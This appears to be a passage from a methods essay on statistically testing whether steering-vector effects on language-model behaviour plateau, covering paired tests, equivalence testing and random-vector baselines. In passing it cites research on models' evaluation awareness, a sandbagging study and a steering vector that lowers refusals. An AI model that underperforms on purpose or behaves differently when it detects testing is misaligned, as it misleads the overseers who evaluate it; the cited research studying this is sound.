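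Greedy decoding can also turn prediction noise into data noise. In Miller's example, where chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it rounds every chance above 50% up to 1 and every chance below 50% down to 0. This removes the prediction variance but triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4, and collecting more responses to the same prompts cannot reduce it. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise dominated at a sampling temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, where sampling is less random, but the total noise was about the same.

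Rounding can also move the average. If the items' chances are spread evenly between one-third and 1, the mean is 67% under sampling and 75% under greedy decoding. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If the answer is a single token, the experimenter can record its probability directly, which removes the prediction noise without rounding. Otherwise, it is better to sample several responses.

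Flips under greedy decoding should also be read cautiously. *The Vulnerability Window* measured how strongly each model preferred one response before compression, and compared this margin with the size of the disturbance that compression caused. Across 30 combinations of model and compression method, at least 88.9% of the flips occurred where the margin was less than twice the typical disturbance. If steering works similarly, many flips between α = 2 and α = 8 will come from prompts that were close to a tie, and almost any disturbance of that size might have flipped them. Repeating the greedy run cannot reveal this, because nothing changes between runs. Rerunning the sweep with trivially reworded prompts would give a more useful noise floor.

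### Prompts that never move

An item table can be perfectly stable because the vector does nothing. Suppose a different sweep finds yes labels on the same 28 prompts at every strength, including α = 0. No labels flip, so the paired standard error is zero. But an inert vector explains this better than saturation does, because saturation requires some labels to change from their unsteered values and then stay changed as the strength increases.

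In the invented sweep, 14 items showed the behaviour without steering and 27 did at α = 2. Suppose the 27 include the original 14, and all 27 kept showing the behaviour through α = 8, as in version A. The evidence for saturation comes mainly from the 13 items that changed. The original 14 already had the label that steering pushes toward, and the vector may be unable to change the 12 items that never showed the behaviour. Although all 13 kept their new labels, the reversal rate among similar items could still be up to 21%, at 95% confidence. An experimenter should therefore report how many items changed at the first step and how many of those stayed changed, as well as the totals.

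Prompts that never respond to steering are common. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of its prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. At a strength of 8, the preference between the two answers almost always shifted, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. If prompts like these are keeping a plateau at 70%, steering strongly enough to change them might make the model's responses too poor to be worth grading.

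### Prompts that move the wrong way

A flat average can also hide prompts that respond strongly in opposite directions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 on 40 sets of two-option questions. At each strength, they recorded the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They fitted a straight line to these values for each question and called its slope the steerability.

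The slopes varied widely within every set of questions. Some questions had negative slopes, so steering toward the behaviour made the model less inclined to show it. These questions, which Tan and colleagues called anti-steerable, made up almost half of several sets. In sets with a low typical slope, the slopes often formed two separate clusters, sometimes one on each side of zero. If half the questions had a slope of +1 and half had −1, the average would be flat at every strength, even though steering affected every question.

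Much of the variation came from the format. The model was easier to steer when the target answer was a particular letter or word, such as "B" or "Yes", even though the researchers had balanced these when they built the vectors. Which answer was easier to steer towards varied between question sets. In a multiple-choice sweep, splitting the flips by the position of the target answer can reveal this effect. If the gains come mostly from questions where the target is option A and the losses from those where it is option B, the flat average is partly an artefact of the layout.

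A slope fitted across the whole sweep is not much use for finding a plateau, because an item that jumps at the first strength and then stops can have the same slope as one that climbs steadily. Fitting slopes only over the flat stretch would be more informative. Slopes near zero for nearly every item would support saturation, while a spread around zero wider than reruns produce would point to changes that cancel out.

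Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern on 36 of these question sets with Llama 2 7B. Steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across sets. They compared only the steered and unsteered models, mostly at one strength, so the result applies more to the first step of a sweep than to its flat part. Steering was more reliable when the difference between the two examples in each pair used to build the vector had a consistent direction across pairs. In a later thesis, Braun adds that steering can have a negligible effect on individual questions even when its average effect is positive.

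Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 data sets. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the spread of the activations within the two groups of examples, and this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. The ratio helps predict which behaviours a vector will change, but not which prompts will not respond, because they measured steerability as a slope averaged over each data set.

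The unsteered results may not show which prompts will respond at a given strength either. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, studied how models read words such as "some", which often implies "not all". Such words carry their implications to different degrees. Steering every item by the same amount made the implied reading much more common in all four models, but the ranking of the items afterwards had almost no correlation with their ranking before (between −0.02 and 0.05). When Cho steered different groups of items at different strengths, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.39. Cho altered stored representations and measured their similarity to two possible readings, without generating text, so the result is only suggestive for behaviour rates. Still, it is a reason to keep every item's label at every strength.

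### The derail experiment

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, August 2026) shows what item labels add to a sweep of ordinary size. The study gave language models 100 requests that conflicted mildly with the values they usually express, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Llama 3.3 70B responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question instead of an answer, which the study calls a derail.

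Jalal-Kamali built a steering vector from half the requests by taking the average activation on those that led to derails and subtracting the average on those that did not. The activations came from layer 40 of 80, at the last token before the response, and the vector had a length of one. Jalal-Kamali then steered every token position on the remaining 50 requests, using greedy decoding, and a panel of language models labelled the responses by majority vote. The typical residual norm at layer 40 was 12.1, so the largest vector added was about as long as the activation itself.

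| Steering strength α | Push relative to the typical norm | Derails (of 50) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 99% | 0 | 0% |
| −6 | 50% | 2 | 4% |
| −3 | 25% | 8 | 16% |
| 0 | none | 20 | 40% |
| 3 | 25% | 25 | 50% |
| 6 | 50% | 30 | 60% |
| 12 | 99% | 43 | 86% |

The rate rises at every step, and the responses stayed fluent even at the two extremes, so there is no plateau. Parts of the curve could still be mistaken for one. The count differs by only two between −12 and −6, but the rate there is so close to zero that it can't fall much further.

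The step from 3 to 6 is harder to judge from the totals. If the two sets of 50 labels were independent, the change would be 10 points plus or minus 19, and an experimenter who had tested only those two strengths might report that the effect had levelled off. Comparing the labels request by request could change that conclusion. If five requests produced a derail only at 6 and none only at 3, the interval would run from about 2 to 18 points, which excludes zero. If 15 produced one only at 6 and ten only at 3, the interval would be as wide as it was under independence.

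At the extremes, none of the 50 requests changed in the wrong direction. All 20 that led to derails without steering stopped doing so at −12. At +12, Jalal-Kamali's p-value from McNemar's test, which uses only the items that flipped, matches 23 requests starting to lead to derails and none stopping. Braun and colleagues, by contrast, found that about a third moved the wrong way in their tests. The difference may arise partly because a label doesn't show a small shift in the wrong direction that a logit difference would record, and partly because Jalal-Kamali's steering was much stronger.

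The study also provides a noise floor for the unsteered model. The original responses came from a company's hosted version of Llama with its default sampling settings, while the steering experiment used greedy decoding on a local copy. Responses from the two set-ups received the same label on 48 of the 50 requests, even though the software, the decoding and the round of judging all differed. Inconsistent judging alone could account for the two changed labels. When the judges relabelled 216 responses from the wider study with the same instructions, they reproduced the original label 96.3% of the time, which would mean about two changes in 50.

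The 23 flips at +12 are far above this floor, but the net gain of five between 0 and 3 is not, because two flips in 50 are compatible with a true flip rate of up to 13%, or nearly seven items. The evidence for a real effect at small strengths is the steady rise across the whole sweep. The floor also applies only to α = 0. Steering to 3 or 6 brings the rate to between 50% and 60%, where more requests may lie near the boundary between a derail and an answer, so small disturbances could flip more of them. Testing whether the rate really changes between those two strengths would require reruns at both.

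## Tests for a change and tests for no change

Experimenters can test the item labels from a sweep for evidence that the behaviour rate changed between strengths (a significance test) or that it changed by less than the margin δ (an equivalence test). A plateau claim needs an equivalence test, but researchers in many fields run only a significance test and treat a nonsignificant result as proof of no change.

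### McNemar's test for two strengths

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if nothing had really changed. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. For two strengths tested on the same items, McNemar's exact test gives the p-value in three steps:

1. Count the items that gained the behaviour between the two strengths (b) and those that lost it (c), and set the others aside.
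2. Assume that the average rate did not change. Each flip is then as likely to be a gain as a loss, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.
3. Calculate the probability that the less common kind of flip would occur as rarely as it did, or more rarely, and double it (up to a maximum of 1).

The test assumes that the items are independent, so including several variants of one template would make the p-value too small. If the invented sweep gained 13 items and lost none between α = 0 and α = 2, p is 2 ÷ 2¹³, or about 0.0002. Chance alone would therefore be very unlikely to produce the change at the first step.

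*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided form of the test to check whether speeding up or compressing a language model has made it less accurate. In one comparison, a drop of only 0.79 points across several benchmarks gave a p-value of 0.00002. This form counts only losses of accuracy as evidence. Behaviour that seems to have reached a plateau may still be rising or falling, so an experimenter should normally use the two-sided form.

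With few flips, the exact test cannot give a small p-value. If all f flips go the same way, p is 2 ÷ 2^f, which is 0.0625 for five flips and 0.031 for six. In the derail study, the count rose from 25 to 30 of 50 requests between strengths 3 and 6. This 10-point rise could not have been significant, whatever the individual labels were. The lowest possible p-value is 0.0625, which requires five gains and no losses. With 15 gains and ten losses, p would be 0.42. Jalal-Kamali also compared each end of the same sweep with no steering and got p-values of 0.0000019 at −12 and 0.00000024 at +12.

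The exact test is also stricter than it needs to be. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculates how often several versions of the test would report a change when there was none. With 35 to 60 pairs and a threshold of 5%, the exact test's average false alarm rate was only 2.1%. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its average false alarm rate was 3.7% for the same sample sizes, and the rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios examined. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 25 points, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and the mid-p test needed 43.

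For five gains and no losses, the mid-p value is 0.031. The same step in the derail study could therefore be significant under one reasonable version of the test and not under another. An experimenter should choose the version before seeing the labels.

### Several strengths at once

Comparing α = 2 with α = 8 leaves out the labels at 4 and 6. Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to any number of strengths. Let k be the number of strengths, C the number of yes labels at one strength, R the number of yes labels for one item across all strengths, and N the total number of yes labels. Then

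Q = (k − 1) × (k × ΣC² − N²) ÷ (k × N − ΣR²)

where the first sum runs over strengths and the second over items. Q is large when the totals differ a lot between strengths compared with how much individual items change their labels. If strength makes no difference, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, and statistical software converts it into a p-value.

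The experimenter should calculate Q only over the flat stretch. Suppose one item switches back and forth and accounts for every change between α = 2 and α = 8. With α = 0 included, Q is 50.6 and p is below one in a billion, but this only confirms the jump at the first step. Over the four nonzero strengths, Q is 3 and the chi-square distribution gives p = 0.39.

Even that figure is misleading, because the approximation is reliable only when a reasonable number of items change. With a single changing item, every rearrangement of its two yes and two no labels gives the same Q, so the correct p-value is 1. When few items change, it is safer to shuffle the labels within each item many times and count how often Q is at least as large as its original value.

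Cochran's Q does not use the order of the strengths, so it is not very sensitive to a steady climb. A trend test uses the order:

1. Give each strength a score equal to its distance from the average strength. For 2, 4, 6 and 8, the scores are −3, −1, 1 and 3.
2. Add up the scores of all the yes labels. A rising rate gives a positive total and a falling rate a negative one.
3. Shuffle each item's four labels among the four strengths, separately for every item, and recalculate the total.
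4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of totals, including the original, that are at least as far from zero as the original.

Counting the original result along with the shuffled ones prevents a p-value of zero. Jalal-Kamali applied the same rule when testing whether a classifier could predict derails from the model's activations. From layer 16 onward, accuracy was higher with the real labels than in any of the 200 runs with shuffled labels, so p was 1/201, or about 0.005.

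An example shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose the counts at the four nonzero strengths had been 26, 27, 28 and 30, close to the earlier slow climb from 65% to 74%, and every item that gained the behaviour kept it at higher strengths. Four items would then change labels during the sweep.

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cochran–Armitage trend test | 0.32 |
| McNemar's exact test, α = 2 against α = 8 | 0.125 |
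| Cochran's Q, with labels shuffled within items | 0.06 |
| Trend test, with labels shuffled within items | 0.005 |

The Cochran–Armitage test is the usual trend test for yes-or-no data, and it uses the same total score, which is 13 here. But it was designed for experiments that give each dose to a different group of subjects, so it treats the 160 labels as coming from 160 separate prompts. Under that assumption, chance alone would typically move the total by about 13. Shuffling within items typically moves it by less than 5, because the 36 items that never change add no noise. An experimenter who uses the Cochran–Armitage test on reused items can therefore mistake a real increase for no change.

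The shuffled trend test assumes that, if strength has no effect, every order of an item's labels is equally likely. A small p-value is therefore evidence that strength affects at least some of the prompts, but not necessarily that the average rate is rising. Strength might switch the behaviour on for some prompts and off for others without changing the average. If gains and losses were equally common among similar prompts, four changing items would all change in the same direction one time in eight. To test the average alone, the experimenter can calculate one trend score per item and randomly reverse the signs of whole scores instead of shuffling labels. In this example that gives p = 0.125, the same as McNemar's test.

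### Resampling whole items

The bootstrap gives an interval instead of a p-value. To apply it to a change between two strengths, the experimenter puts each item's labels in a row, with one column per strength, and resamples whole rows so that each item's labels stay together. The middle 90% or 95% of the resampled changes is the interval. If the prompts come from templates, the experimenter should resample whole templates.

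Resampling each strength separately would break this link and usually widen the interval. Wang illustrates this with two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on 500 programming problems. Resampling the runs separately showed no meaningful difference between them. Resampling whole problems gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, which rose to 3.5 after averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

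The bootstrap works reasonably well for version B of the item table, where nine items gained the behaviour between α = 2 and α = 8 and eight lost it. It fails for version A, where one item gained the behaviour and none lost it. About 36% of the resamples leave that item out and show no change, and the rest include it at least once and show a rise. No resample can show a fall, so the 95% interval of 0 to 7.5 points would rule out any decline on the evidence of a single item.

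### What a non-significant result leaves open

A high p-value from McNemar's exact test does not prove that nothing changed, because the test can give the same p-value whether the data rule out most large changes or hardly any. Between α = 2 and α = 8, the test gives p = 1, the highest possible value, for both versions of the item table. The 95% interval for the change, however, runs from about −2 to +7 points in version A and from −18 to +23 in version B.

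Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned medical researchers against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. They describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also discuss 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but all 24 trials combined showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

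A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. For McNemar's test, Kübler and colleagues give an approximate formula, which in two-sided form is

power ≈ 1 − Φ(1.96 − change × √(n ÷ flip rate))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve lying below x standard deviations. Suppose the true rate rises by 9 points between α = 2 and α = 8. With 40 items, the power is about 14% if 42.5% of items flip, as in version B, and about 31% if 15% flip. An experimenter would therefore miss this climb most of the time, and the exact test would miss it even more often than the formula suggests.

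In the derail study, some differences between models remained but lost statistical significance when the sample shrank. Jalal-Kamali compared six models on 100 items in each of three categories, then repeated the analysis without the 20 items per category used to write the grading rules. Twelve comparisons lost significance because the smaller sample had less power, although the rates had hardly moved.

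Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, cites an estimate that about half of scientific papers wrongly present non-significant results as showing no effect. To report McNemar's result accurately for a steering sweep, the experimenter would say that they found no statistically significant change between α = 2 and α = 8, and then give the interval.

### Two one-sided tests

In an equivalence test, the experimenter assumes that the change is at least as large as the margin and tries to reject that assumption. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the most common method, two one-sided tests. Let d be the measured change and SE its standard error, calculated from the item labels.

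1. Fix the margin δ before running the sweep.
2. Test whether the true change could be a rise of δ or more. Reject this if (δ − d) ÷ SE is above 1.645.
3. Test whether it could be a fall of δ or more. Reject this if (δ + d) ÷ SE is above 1.645.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests reject.

The experimenter can reach the same decision by checking whether the whole 90% interval for the change lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% risk of error in one direction.

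With a margin of 10 points, version B clearly fails because its 90% interval runs from about −14 to +19. Version A passes under the normal approximation, which gives an interval from −1.6 to +6.6. But that approximation is unreliable with only one flip, and more careful methods put version A just outside the margin.

One such method puts an upper limit on the share of items that flip, because the rate cannot change by more than that share. With one flip in 40 items, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limit is 11.3%, slightly above the margin. This limit is conservative because it allows for every unseen flip going the same way. One flip in 46 items would have passed, as would no flips in 29.

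Nam's score test is less conservative. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a standard choice for paired yes-or-no data. The test calculates the standard error assuming that the true change equals the margin. If the rate had risen by 10 points, at least 10% of the items should have flipped, so the standard error in version A grows from 2.5 to 4.7 points. The p-value against a rise of 10 points is then 0.057, so version A narrowly fails the test. With a margin of zero, the score test becomes the large-sample version of McNemar's test.

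Nam's test leaves out any item without a valid response at both strengths. Hengelbrock and colleagues use a regression method that keeps such items and gains power, but it assumes that whether a response is missing does not depend on what it would have shown. That assumption is doubtful when strong steering makes the text incoherent.

As Lakens points out, combining a significance test with an equivalence test allows four outcomes:

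| Significant change? | Equivalent within 10 points? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the jump from α = 0 to α = 2 |
| no | yes | version A, by the normal approximation |
| yes | yes | a 3-point rise in 2,000 items, of which 15% flip |
| no | no | version B |

In the third case, the 90% interval runs from about 1.6 to 4.4 points. The rate is almost certainly still rising, but by too little to matter under the agreed margin, so the range counts as a plateau. In version B, the data are inconclusive, so the experimenter needs more items.

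### The probability that the change is small

An equivalence test gives a decision with a known error rate, but not the probability that the change is within the margin. A Bayesian calculation gives that probability if the experimenter states beforehand how plausible different changes are. Bowyer and colleagues show how to do this for a table of four counts, and their method also works for the item table. The experimenter adds one to each count and uses the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes possible sets of true shares. The experimenter then draws many random sets of shares from this distribution and, for each set, subtracts the share of items that lose the behaviour from the share that gain it. The proportion of these differences between −10 and +10 points is the probability of equivalence.

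The probability that the change lies inside the margin is about 96% for version A and 68% for version B. A rule that requires 95% would accept version A. Halsey describes a stricter rule, which requires the whole 95% credible interval to lie inside the margin. Version A narrowly fails this rule, because the probability of a rise above 10 points is 3.4% and the rule allows only 2.5% at each end.

With so few flips, the starting assumption matters. Adding one to each count is like adding four imaginary items, two of which flip, and version A has only one real flip. An experimenter with good reason to expect few flips could justify an assumption that gives a higher probability, but should choose it before the sweep and report the result under both assumptions.

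A likelihood ratio requires no assumptions about which changes are plausible, but it compares only two specific possibilities. For each one, the experimenter finds the flip rates that best fit the data and calculates how probable they make the observed labels. The labels in version A are 2.8 times as probable if the rate did not change as they are if it rose by 10 points. In version B the ratio is 1.3. Halsey cites a proposal to treat a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong, and both versions fall well below 8. Forty items with a single flip favour a plateau, but less strongly than the normal approximation suggests.

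### Choosing and defending a margin

Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, explain that an equivalence test has little power if the margin is very small, and that a claim of equivalence is meaningless if the margin is very large.

The best basis for a margin is the decision that depends on the result. An experimenter choosing between α = 2 and α = 8 can decide how much extra behaviour would justify the extra damage to the model's text. In a safety evaluation, a rise of 2 points in harmful answers might matter, so a margin of 10 would be hard to defend. The size of the original effect is also a useful guide. Steering raised the invented rate by 32.5 points at the first step, so a margin of 10 would allow a further change nearly a third as large. Claiming that the effect has almost stopped growing might require a margin of 3 or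 5.

When neither theory nor a practical decision supplies a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher's resources can reliably detect. The drawback is that a small budget produces a wide margin. With 40 items and a flip rate like version B's, the margin would be about 30 points, almost as large as the effect of steering. Lakens notes that such a wide margin at least shows readers how little the data rule out.

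*Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), a letter by the same two medical statisticians, shows how much can depend on this choice. They criticised a trial that had found adenoid surgery ineffective against ear infections, because its 95% interval was compatible with an 18-point reduction in risk. The trial was designed to detect a 25-point reduction. By that standard, the data did rule out a worthwhile benefit, but a patient might well consider an 18-point reduction worthwhile.

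Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, conclude that researchers should report the smallest margin the data support at a confidence level chosen in advance, rather than test against a fixed margin. At the 95% level, Nam's method gives a margin of about 10.5 points for version A and 19.5 for version B. Readers can then compare these margins with whatever change matters to them.

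Westlake made a similar proposal in the 1970s, but other statisticians recast the problem as a test with a fixed margin, and drug regulators adopted that version. Critics object that a margin calculated from the data passes its own test by construction. One critic says an identical repeat of the experiment would pass at that margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that error rates for such a test are irrelevant, because the reported margin is an upper limit on the true change and holds with 95% probability. Someone deciding whether to steer harder can use this limit to work out the most behaviour they might give up by not doing so. This is a good reason to report the supported margin in every sweep, but anyone who wants to write "the effect plateaus" still has to say how large a change would contradict the claim.

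The guarantee holds only if the experimenter fixes the confidence level beforehand. An experimenter who calculates the supported margin at 99%, 95%, 90% and 80%, then reports whichever looks best, loses the guarantee because the choice of level depended on the data. Koobs and Koning solve this with e-values, measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. A curve of margins built from e-values remains valid, in a slightly different sense, even if the experimenter chooses a point on it after seeing the whole curve. Experimenters can also easily combine independent studies by multiplying their e-values.

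An experimenter who chooses an ordinary margin after seeing the results should say so. *Sample-Conditional Mixtures of Entropy Estimators for Short Sequences* (2026) does this for the margin of 2 percentage points it uses to compare the power of two statistical methods in nine settings. The intervals ruled out a deficit larger than 0.6 points in every setting, so the conclusion would have held with a much smaller margin. In version B, by contrast, an experimenter who saw an interval ending at 19 and then chose a margin of 20 would be certain to find a plateau.

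### How many items an equivalence test needs

If the true change is zero, the number of items needed for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × flip rate ÷ δ²

This is Lakens's formula for paired data, adapted to yes-or-no labels. The 1.28 replaces the 0.84 of an ordinary power calculation because the estimate can miss the margin on either side. For a margin of 10 points:

| | 15% of items flip | 42.5% of items flip |
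|---|---|---|
| Fewest items that can pass, if the measured change is exactly zero | 41 | 115 |
| 80% power, true change of zero | about 130 | about 365 |
| 80% power, true rise of 3 points | about 190 | about 535 |

With 40 items, a test that uses the normal approximation can pass at a margin of 10 points only if at most four items flip. An experiment of that size with sampled responses may therefore be unable to establish a plateau, even if the true curve is flat. Halving the margin to 5 points multiplies the numbers in the first two rows by four. The last row grows far more, because a true rise of 3 points would then be only 2 points below the margin.

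The experimenter can estimate the flip rate from a pilot sweep. If rerunning prompts at one strength produces nearly as many flips as changing the strength, averaging several responses per prompt will reduce the number of prompts needed.

Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip, since they add work without helping to detect a change. This can work for a plateau test too, but the experimenter must rescale the margin. If the experimenter drops 20 of 40 items because they never flip, a change of four items becomes 20 percentage points instead of 10, even though the model behaves the same.

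### Many comparisons

An experimenter who runs McNemar's test on all six pairs of nonzero strengths, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has up to a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it from 0.05 to 0.0083. The smallest result that passes the exact test is then eight flips, all in the same direction.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Jalal-Kamali used it for 330 comparisons between models, 124 of which remained significant. When planning the study, Jalal-Kamali took 0.001 as a representative threshold after correction, which would require 11 flips in one direction. For a true difference between 30% and 0%, the chance of reaching that threshold was 1.7% with 20 items and 92% with 50.

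These corrections protect against finding changes that aren't there, but they also make real changes harder to find. A report that no difference between strengths was significant after correction is therefore even weaker evidence for a plateau than a single nonsignificant result without correction.

With equivalence tests, by contrast, the experimenter can claim a plateau only if all six pairs pass. If any pair's true rates differ by more than the margin, that pair has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the risk of a false plateau is at most 5% without any correction. The experimenter still needs the wider 99.1% intervals described earlier to report a range for each difference and have all six ranges hold simultaneously.

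Requiring all six pairs to pass reduces power, because the claim fails if even one pair fails by chance. To be sure of 80% power for all six pairs when the true rates are equal, the experimenter needs up to two-thirds more items, for a total of about 215 if 15% flip between each pair and 605 if 42.5% do.

### Choosing strengths after seeing the results

Most experimenters don't know in advance where a plateau might start, so they look at the curve and pick the flattest part, which can make noise look like a plateau. Suppose the true rate rises by 3 points at every step of a sweep with eight strengths, and the labels at different strengths are independent. With 40 items at each strength, any two neighbouring counts have about a 27% chance of differing by at most one, so on average about two of the seven steps will look flat by chance.

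Choosing the starting point causes a further bias. A strength looks like the start of a plateau when its rate is well above the rate at the previous strength and close to the rate at the next. This is more likely when chance has pushed its count up. Chance has not raised the later counts in the same way, so a real climb after the starting point looks smaller than it is. If an experimenter defines the start as the first strength after which no change is significant, using fewer items makes the plateau appear to start earlier, because fewer changes are significant.

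The strength with the highest observed rate also tends to look better than it is. If the true rate is 70% at all four nonzero strengths and the labels are independent, the highest of the four measured rates will average about 77.5% with 40 items. An experimenter who quotes that rate will overstate the effect by 7 or 8 points on average. The bias is much smaller if most items keep the same label across strengths, as in version A, because the four rates then rise and fall together.

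The remedy is to choose the strengths on one set of items and test them on another. Splitting 40 items in half would leave 20 for the test, too few for the exact limit on flips to fall within a 10-point margin even if no item flips. It would be better to treat the original sweep as a pilot, fix the range and the margin, and then collect new items. Running 130 new prompts at the four nonzero strengths takes 520 responses, compared with 200 in the original sweep.

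## Comparing the effect with random directions

The tests in the previous section account for chance in the choice of prompts. They can show that a steering vector changes behaviour, but not that its direction matters. If any vector of the same size would raise the rate from 35% to about 70% and hold it there, the flat stretch in the invented sweep would not depend on the concept the vector was meant to represent, such as flattery. Testing more prompts would not reveal this, because the experimenter would steer all of them with the same vector.

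*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) steers a model with a vector built from 16 pairs of prompts, each contrasting a test with real use. A permutation test on the questions gave p below 0.0001 for a drop in refusals, and p = 0.073 for a drop in how often the model's output stated that it was being tested. The vector almost certainly lowered refusals, but the p-value doesn't show whether it did so by changing how the model represented its situation, or whether an arbitrary vector would have lowered them too.

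### Ranking the vector among random ones

To find out, the experimenter repeats the sweep with random vectors:

1. Draw each entry of a new vector from a bell curve, so that every direction is equally likely, and scale the vector to the length of the real one.
2. Run it on the same prompts at the same strengths, with the same decoding and grader.
3. Calculate one number chosen in advance, such as the average rate over the nonzero strengths minus the unsteered rate.
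4. Repeat this for B random vectors, and count how many (r) do at least as well as the real vector.

The p-value is then

p = (r + 1) ÷ (B + 1)

If the real vector were another random one, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 vectors. The formula gives the chance that it would rank at least as high as it did. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so with 24 random vectors p cannot fall below 0.04, however large the real vector's effect. The p-value of 0.20 in the sandbagging study, *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, corresponds to four of 24 random vectors having an effect at least as large as the real one's.

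For 40 prompts at four nonzero strengths, the cost rises quickly:

| Random vectors | Smallest possible p | Extra responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 1,600 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 3,840 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 15,840 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 159,840 |

Using more random vectors makes the p-value finer, but the precision of the real vector's own rate still depends on the 40 prompts.

Flatness would be a poor choice of number in step 3, because a vector that does nothing gives the flattest curve. An experimenter who reports the real vector at its best strength must also report each random vector at its best strength, or the comparison will favour the real one.

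For a plateau, it also helps to rank the vectors separately at each strength. Suppose the invented sweep came with 99 random vectors:

| Steering strength α | Rate with the real vector | Average rate with random vectors | Random vectors that match the real one | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.5% | 36% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 70% | 42% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 67.5% | 50% | 6 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 70% | 60% | 21 | 0.22 |

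At α = 2, random vectors barely change the rate, while the real one nearly doubles it. At α = 8, about a fifth of the random vectors do as well as the real one, so that part of the flat line is weak evidence that the concept is still having an effect. The difference between the columns falls from 31.5 points to 10, but this doesn't show that the concept's own effect shrank. The random vectors may be triggering the behaviour on the same prompts where the real vector had already triggered it at α = 2, leaving nothing for a disturbance to add. The item labels would help to settle this. Either way, the experimenter should attribute the plateau to the vector's direction only at strengths where the real vector clearly beats the random ones.

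### Matching the disturbance instead of the length

Vectors of equal length do not necessarily disturb a model equally. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, propose matching them on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and unsteered models, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved. For a small push along a vector v of length one,

divergence ≈ ½ × α² × vᵀFv

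where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to movement in each direction. If they are four times as sensitive to one vector as to another, the same α produces four times the divergence. To make the two comparable, the experimenter has to halve the strength of the first.

The change in a behaviour score then works out as

change in score ≈ √(2 × divergence) × vᵀg ÷ √(vᵀFv)

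where g is the gradient of the score, the direction in activation space that raises it fastest. Once the divergence is fixed, the rest of the expression depends only on where v points, which is what the comparison is meant to isolate. Matching on length leaves vᵀFv free to vary. If the outputs barely respond to most random directions, a random vector of the right length is too weak an opponent, and the real vector can win merely by disturbing the model more.

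Luo and colleagues measure the divergence over 16 output tokens on neutral prompts that are not used in the behaviour test. They adjust each vector's strength until its divergence lies between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour scores. The match holds only for those neutral prompts, that output length, that model and one operating point, and they warn against extrapolating to other strengths. In a sweep, the experimenter would have to measure the real vector's divergence at every strength and match each random vector to it.

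### Three families of comparison vectors

A steering vector built from real text is not a typical random direction, even if the concept behind it is irrelevant. It tends to lie where the model's activations vary most, and pushes there may have larger effects than pushes elsewhere. Luo and colleagues therefore compare the real vector with three families:

- Isotropic vectors point in any direction with equal probability.
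- Subspace vectors are random mixtures of the eight main axes along which the model's activations vary.
- Sign-randomised vectors come from the same pairs of examples as the real vector. For each pair, a coin toss decides whether to reverse the difference between the positive and the negative example before averaging.

The sign-randomised family of directions uses the same texts, layer and construction method as the steering direction, and scrambles only the labels. Luo and colleagues chose it in advance as their strictest comparison.

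The main test measured how far a vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B shifted the difference between the logits of the two answers on 128 two-option questions. The average shift was 4.23. The comparison then used 960 vectors, 320 from each of three families, at matched divergence. A pilot with 100 per family could not have met the threshold of p < 0.01, because the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, and the Holm correction for three comparisons multiplies that by three, giving about 0.03.

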